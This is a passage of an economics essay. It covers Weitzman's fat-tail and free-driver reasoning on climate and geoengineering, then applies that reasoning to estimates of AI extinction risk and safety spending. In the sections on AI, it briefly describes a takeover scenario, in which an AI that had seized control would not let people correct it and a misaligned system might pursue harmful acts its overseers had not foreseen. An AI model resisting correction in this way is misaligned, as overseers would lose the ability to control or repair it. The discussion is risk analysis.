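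Standard models assume that damage rises roughly with the square of warming. In DICE, 12°C of warming still leaves 74 percent of consumption. Weitzman found this implausible, since with about that much warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where outdoor heat could sometimes kill within hours. In his alternative, 6°C leaves half of consumption and 12°C leaves 1 percent. He admitted that all such damage functions are "made up" for extreme temperatures.

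With DICE's damage function, the society would pay almost nothing to avoid any concentration up to 1,000 parts per million. With the alternative damage function, the amount it would pay to avoid 750 parts per million depends on the tail of the distribution for climate sensitivity, even though all three versions of that distribution have the same median and the same chance of exceeding 4.5°C.

| Tail | Chance of at least 12°C | Share of consumption the society would give up |
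|---|---|---|
| Thin (normal) | 0.02% | 19% |
| Intermediate (lognormal) | 0.41% | 42% |
| Fat (Pareto) | 2.3% | 73% |

The real spread seems to be wider. Weitzman's formula reproduces the 42 percent, but it gives about 2 percent for the thin-tailed distribution and 86 percent for the fat-tailed one.

Other assumptions matter as much. Weitzman capped warming at 18°C. Lowering the cap to 12°C cuts the intermediate figure from 42 to 9 percent, and raising it to 24°C increases the figure to 62 percent. With the original cap, raising η from 3 to 4 increases the figure from 42 to 78 percent. Ramsey's rule then gives a higher discount rate, but the society's greater aversion to catastrophe outweighs it. Nordhaus's preferred values, with η at 2 and pure impatience at 1.5 percent a year, reduce the figure to about 1 percent. They imply a discount rate of 5.5 percent, nearly the same as Weitzman's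 6, so people can agree on the discount rate and still disagree about how much insurance to buy.

Weitzman pointed out that this makes the disaster less likely rather than compensating anyone afterwards, so it is not insurance in the usual sense. He left out the cost of meeting each target, so his numbers show how much protection could be worth under his assumptions, but not which target is best.

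### When one actor can decide for everyone

The discussion so far has assumed a single society choosing how much protection to buy, but climate policy involves many countries, and each would prefer the others to pay for cutting emissions. Economists call this free riding. Geoengineering creates the reverse problem, because one country could cool the whole planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, at a cost of perhaps $8 billion a year. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) used the term "free driver" for a country that can do this cheaply enough to ignore the cost.

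Suppose five countries with equal populations prefer 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8 units of cooling. The average preference is 2.8. But if any country can add particles and none can remove them, the country that prefers 8 raises the level to 8, and the other four get more cooling than they want.

Weitzman assumed that each excess unit does three times as much harm as each missing unit, which makes the total harm in the example easy to calculate.

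| Level of cooling | Harm from too much (× 3) | Harm from too little | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| 2.8 | 16.2 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| 8 | 78 | 0 | 78 |

The best level is 1, well below the average. A vote can find it without anyone calculating the harm. Under Weitzman's rule, raising the level takes three-quarters of the votes and lowering it takes one-quarter. Four of the five countries would vote to go from 0 to 1, which is enough. Only three would vote to go on to 2, and only one would vote to return to 0, so the level stays at 1. Weitzman proved that the rule always leads to the least harmful level as long as the required majority matches the harm ratio. If too much and too little were equally harmful, the rule would require a simple majority, and the result would be the median preference of 2.

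The proof needs strong assumptions. Harm must rise in a straight line on both sides of each country's preferred level, and the ratio of three to one, which Weitzman chose "somewhat arbitrarily", must be the same for everyone. The result must also be binding. In the example, the country that wants 8 units gets 1, which gives it the most reason to break the agreement, and it can afford to do so. Weitzman conceded that his proposal was almost surely naïve. But it avoids one problem that has held up climate agreements, because countries don't have to divide up a large bill.

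Geoengineering was Weitzman's main example of a free-driver problem, and AI development looks like another, because one company or government could expose everyone to a dangerous system. Unlike geoengineering, building the most advanced AI costs more than most countries or companies can raise. However, the model only requires that cost does not stop the most eager actor, and AI developers expect customers to repay what they spend. Costs also fall once others can copy a system, which increases the number of potential free drivers.

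Other parts of the model fit AI less well. Weitzman's countries have fixed preferences, but an AI developer may want to move faster only because its rivals are doing so. A binding agreement could then change what developers want as well as what they do. Cooling reaches everyone, whereas AI's profits go mainly to its owners while everyone bears the risk of catastrophe. Voting to reduce the level helps only if it can be reduced. Temperatures returned to normal within a few years of the 1991 Pinatubo eruption, but nobody can recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded.

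Weitzman and the economist Gernot Wagner presented fat tails and free drivers to general readers in *Climate Shock* (2015). Their headline figure was a chance of about 10 percent that warming would eventually exceed 6°C if greenhouse gases reached 700 parts per million, and they argued for a carbon price of at least $40 a ton. The 2012 paper gives 14 or 15 percent at that concentration for each of its three tails, so the headline figure depends little on how fat the tail is, but the chance of exceeding 12°C ranges from about 0.001 percent to 1.9 percent across the three. Nordhaus, reviewing the book in the *New York Review of Books*, put more emphasis on free riding. He proposed a "climate club" whose members would impose tariffs on countries that did not join.

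### Extinction risk as a reason for impatience

Weitzman's discounting work tends to favour spending on the far future, but the risk of extinction is a reason to spend less on it, because a benefit is worth nothing if nobody survives to enjoy it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compared this risk with an individual's risk of death. A purely selfish person discounts for both equally. Someone who cares about descendants as much as about themselves can largely disregard their own death, since children replace those who die, but still discounts for extinction, which leaves no descendants. With a constant population and no other source of impatience, their discount rate equals the yearly probability of extinction.

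Growiec and Prettner concluded that the greater the danger, the weaker the incentive to prevent it, except through measures that people believe will work. Their examples of such measures were pausing dangerous AI development and funding safety research.

The strength of the paradox depends on how much of the danger a measure removes. In their model, if every year of survival is equally good, a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent gives humanity an expected future of about 100 years, and a risk of 0.1 percent gives it 1,000. The paradox is that cutting this year's risk by 0.1 percentage points, while leaving later risks alone, is worth about a tenth of a year in the more dangerous world and a full year in the safer one. But a measure that permanently lowers the yearly risk to 0.1 percent is worth more when the danger is greater. It gains 900 years if the risk was 1 percent, and only 500 if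 it was 0.2 percent.

Nobody knows the yearly risk either, so Weitzman's 1998 argument applies again. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 2 percent forever, the average is 1.05 percent, but the effective rate is about 0.65 percent over one century and 0.24 percent over five centuries. The far future counts mainly in the scenarios where humanity turns out to be fairly safe.

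## How to apply Weitzman's reasoning to AI catastrophe, and where it fails

In his 2009 paper on the dismal theorem, Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen or so possible disasters whose worst outcomes might compare with those of climate change. The others included pandemics, asteroids, nanotechnology and nuclear proliferation. He thought none of them was nearly as critical as climate change, but he admitted this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition". He gave reasons for this judgment only for asteroids and genetically modified crops, not for computers.

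### The knowledge index for AI

Weitzman compared these risks by an index, n + k, where n represents observations and k represents prior knowledge. Asteroids have a high n, and modified crops have a high k. Mutations have undergone natural selection for millions of years, which is a general reason to doubt that a plant bred for human purposes would overrun wild ones. For the climate, both n and k are low.

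AI seems to score low too. Nobody has lived alongside machines that outperform people at everything, so n is zero for the most worrying outcome. Prior knowledge is also weak. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) cite guesses at the chance that AI destroys humanity, ranging from below 0.01 percent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk). In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts can't even list all the events that would need a probability.

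The case for a higher index is that people can test AI systems before and after release, which they can't do with a planet. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. Carpenter and colleagues cite a RAND exercise from 2024 in which access to a language model made little difference to teams planning mock biological attacks. This is empirical evidence, but only about the models of that time.

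Trials count towards n only if they resemble the situation that matters. Growiec and Prettner argue that an AI system that had taken control would not let people correct it, so nobody could learn from that failure by trial and error. Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with people's, might favour harmful acts that its overseers had not imagined. The index is therefore fairly high for ordinary errors and familiar kinds of misuse but very low for a takeover, a difference that a single value for "AI risk" would hide.

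### When the size of the loss is fixed

Economists who write about AI catastrophe mostly treat extinction as a loss of fixed size and give it a probability. Both this approach and the dismal theorem deal with poorly known risks, but the theorem requires uncertainty about how bad the outcome could be, so wide disagreement about the probability of extinction is not by itself a reason to use it. If the loss is fixed and people must decide before learning more, only the average probability matters. For example, an even chance that the risk is 0 or 2 percent is exactly as bad as a risk of 1 percent.

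In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. He valued a year of life at six times a year's consumption, based on the value of a statistical life in the United States. Continuing to use AI is worthwhile until that multiple rises to ten, the ratio of growth to risk.

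With log utility (η = 1), the value of life rises so slowly that people would use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With η = 2, they would stop after 4.5 years, at a total extinction risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead, the ratio of growth to risk is only five, and people should not start using AI at all, even with log utility.

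In a second model, people face the risk once, when they adopt the technology. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if growth would otherwise be 2 percent a year and mortality 1 percent.

| η | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption adds little when η is 2 or more, because utility then has an upper limit. Jones also gives death a fixed utility of zero, which avoids the unlimited fall in utility that drives the dismal theorem.

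Growiec and Prettner used a similar method and reached much stricter conclusions. In their model, a planner decides for everyone, transformative AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, and the rate of pure time preference is 3 percent. At η = 1.5, their preferred value, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent.

Much of the difference comes from how the papers value life. Jones fixed the value of a year of life at six times consumption for every η. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. The value of a year of life then rises steeply with η. The last column below shows their results recalculated with Jones's value of life and nothing else changed.

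| η | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest risk accepted | Highest risk accepted with Jones's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

What people pay for their own safety does not support a value of 47,000, or even 430. A society might still value its survival that highly, as Weitzman suspected when he tried large values of λ, but that would need a separate argument. The authors' value instead follows from where they set the zero point of utility.

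The same choice affects their results for delayed extinction. At η = 1.5, the planner would accept AI that was certain to destroy humanity only if extinction was at least 196 years away. With Jones's value of life, the minimum delay is about 63 years.

Growiec and Prettner also calculated that, at η = 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This figure depends on the economy actually growing at 30 percent a year, which would make up for the loss in about seven years.

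Neither Jones's paper nor Growiec and Prettner's cites Weitzman or uses the theorem. But both papers measure the value of survival in units of consumption, as Weitzman does, so they have the same difficulty with λ.

### Removing a risk and merely reducing it

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumed that AI development would go ahead and asked what to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times yearly consumption per person. With λ at 180 and η at 2, Weitzman's formula says that removing a 1 percent risk entirely is worth 1.8/2.8, or 64 percent, of one year's consumption. Yet Jones's most cautious calculation supports spending only about 1.8 percent:

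0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The last two numbers are the risk and the value of life, as in Weitzman's formula. The first is the effectiveness of spending. Jones assumed that 1 percent more spending would lower the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level, so doubling the budget would only reduce a 1 percent risk to about 0.993 percent. The two answers differ because one is the value of eliminating the risk and the other is the best budget when spending barely reduces it.

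Jones's full model assumes that spending is more effective. In it, half of the 1 percent risk is avoidable, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of that avoidable part. He found that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the optimal share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, although it was zero in a third of them.

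The March 2025 version of this model appears to contain an error in its units. It measures spending in units of ten years' income but the value of life in units of one year's income, then compares the two directly. In consistent units, spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income. Jones valued the life remaining after those ten years at about 120 years of consumption, so lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth 0.4 years of consumption, a quarter of the cost.

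When both are measured in years, the baseline case supports no spending. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, and a 5 percent risk supports spending about 8 percent of income a year. The simulated averages are too high for the same reason. The cautious 1.8 percent also becomes a total over ten years, or 0.18 percent a year.

This does not settle the case against large safety budgets. Jones's baseline gives no weight to future generations. He also cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. His result depends heavily on how much risk each dollar removes, and he had no data on this. His opening comparison to Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a 0.3 percent mortality risk, doesn't help much because, as he points out, there is little reason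 to think that response was optimal.

### When the size of the loss is unknown

Fat tails matter more directly for AI disasters that fall short of extinction. Suppose that accidents costing more than $1 billion happen once a year, and that accidents ten times as costly are ten times as rare. Counting only accidents that cost up to $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, the expected loss is $11.5 billion a year. Four-fifths of it comes from accidents above $10 billion, which happen only once a decade. Without the upper limit, the expected loss would be infinite.

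If accidents ten times as costly are instead a hundred times as rare, the expected loss is $2 billion a year, and only a tenth of it comes from accidents above $10 billion. Ten years of records would contain about ten accidents in either case and would differ mainly in whether one of them was very large, so an insurer could easily choose the wrong tail.

Carpenter and colleagues propose supplementing such records with imagined disasters. They follow the example of an American terrorism insurance programme in which insurers estimate their losses from specific fictional attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. For AI, one group would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how often each might happen and what it would cost. Multiplying frequency by cost gives an expected loss. The groups would then repeat the process with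 new scenarios.

For example, a $2 trillion disaster with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance adds $2 billion to the expected yearly loss. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of thinking of it would include $0.5 billion on average. Separating writers from underwriters can also correct overestimates, because the underwriters can give a frightening but implausible story a very low probability.

Carpenter and colleagues' method resembles Weitzman's reasoning but doesn't use his theorem. They cite him once, for a 2014 paper on climate risk. They say their framework can accommodate extreme losses, but their proofs assume that the loss distribution has a moment-generating function, which rules out a fat tail by Weitzman's definition. They also assume a finite average loss, so the dismal theorem's infinite expected loss cannot arise.

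In Weitzman's terms, good scenarios could raise k but not n. Nobody can check the estimated cost of a disaster that hasn't happened, and underwriters who share a mistaken assumption will repeat it in every round. The exercise is most useful for finding disasters that analysts had missed and ways to prevent them, and much less useful for establishing how fat the tail is.

### Objections to the reasoning

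Bounded utility removes the dismal theorem's infinite values, but someone still has to choose the bound. In the comparison of Jones with Growiec and Prettner, the acceptable risk at η = 1.5 fell from 16 percent to 0.28 percent, even though every number was finite.

The objection that we lack data about the tail is harder to answer. Weitzman replied that small and imprecise probabilities are not zero, and that cutting off the tail at an arbitrary point is also an assumption. Neither this reply nor his comparison with fire insurance determines how much to spend. Carpenter and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of imposing the strictest regulation because someone has imagined the end of the world, without considering how people would respond.

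If the argument applies to AI, it may also apply to every other disaster on Weitzman's list. Weitzman replied that this was no reason to exclude climate change, and that each risk needed its own assessment by n + k. But separate assessments can justify paying more than people have. With λ at 180, removing any one of six independent 1 percent risks is worth 64 percent of a year's consumption, and six such payments would total more than the whole year's consumption. Removing all six together is worth 91 percent. A calculation for AI should therefore include the other large risks.

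AI could also have a fat tail of good outcomes. Jones's table shows that once η is 2 or more, extra consumption cannot justify much extinction risk, but longer lives can. This result assumes that a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledged that many people consider extinction worse, a view that would lower the acceptable risk.

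AI might also prevent other catastrophes, for instance by designing vaccines. Growiec and Prettner reply that it might equally help someone design a pathogen, and that the danger from AI appears to be several orders of magnitude greater than the risks it could remove. The gap is smaller in the estimates they cite from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with roughly 10 percentage points of that from AI. On those figures, AI that eliminated every other risk would offset about two-thirds of the risk it added.

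Another objection is that people will learn about the danger in time to respond, as Nordhaus expected for the climate. Weitzman thought this more plausible for the climate than for biotechnology, because climate disasters develop slowly. For AI, whether people can learn in time depends on the kind of failure. A company can withdraw a faulty system from its own servers within hours, so people can realistically learn from ordinary failures. It would be too late to learn from a takeover, so useful evidence about that risk has to come before deployment.

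Waiting for such evidence has a downside that Jones left out of his calculations, although he noted that delay might be the best policy while safety research can still lower the risk. His second model can be used to make a rough estimate. With η at 2 and an initial extinction risk of 5 percent, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.1 percentage points. If AI would also halve mortality, the delay has to lower the risk by almost 0.6 points, because mortality stays at its current level for another year.
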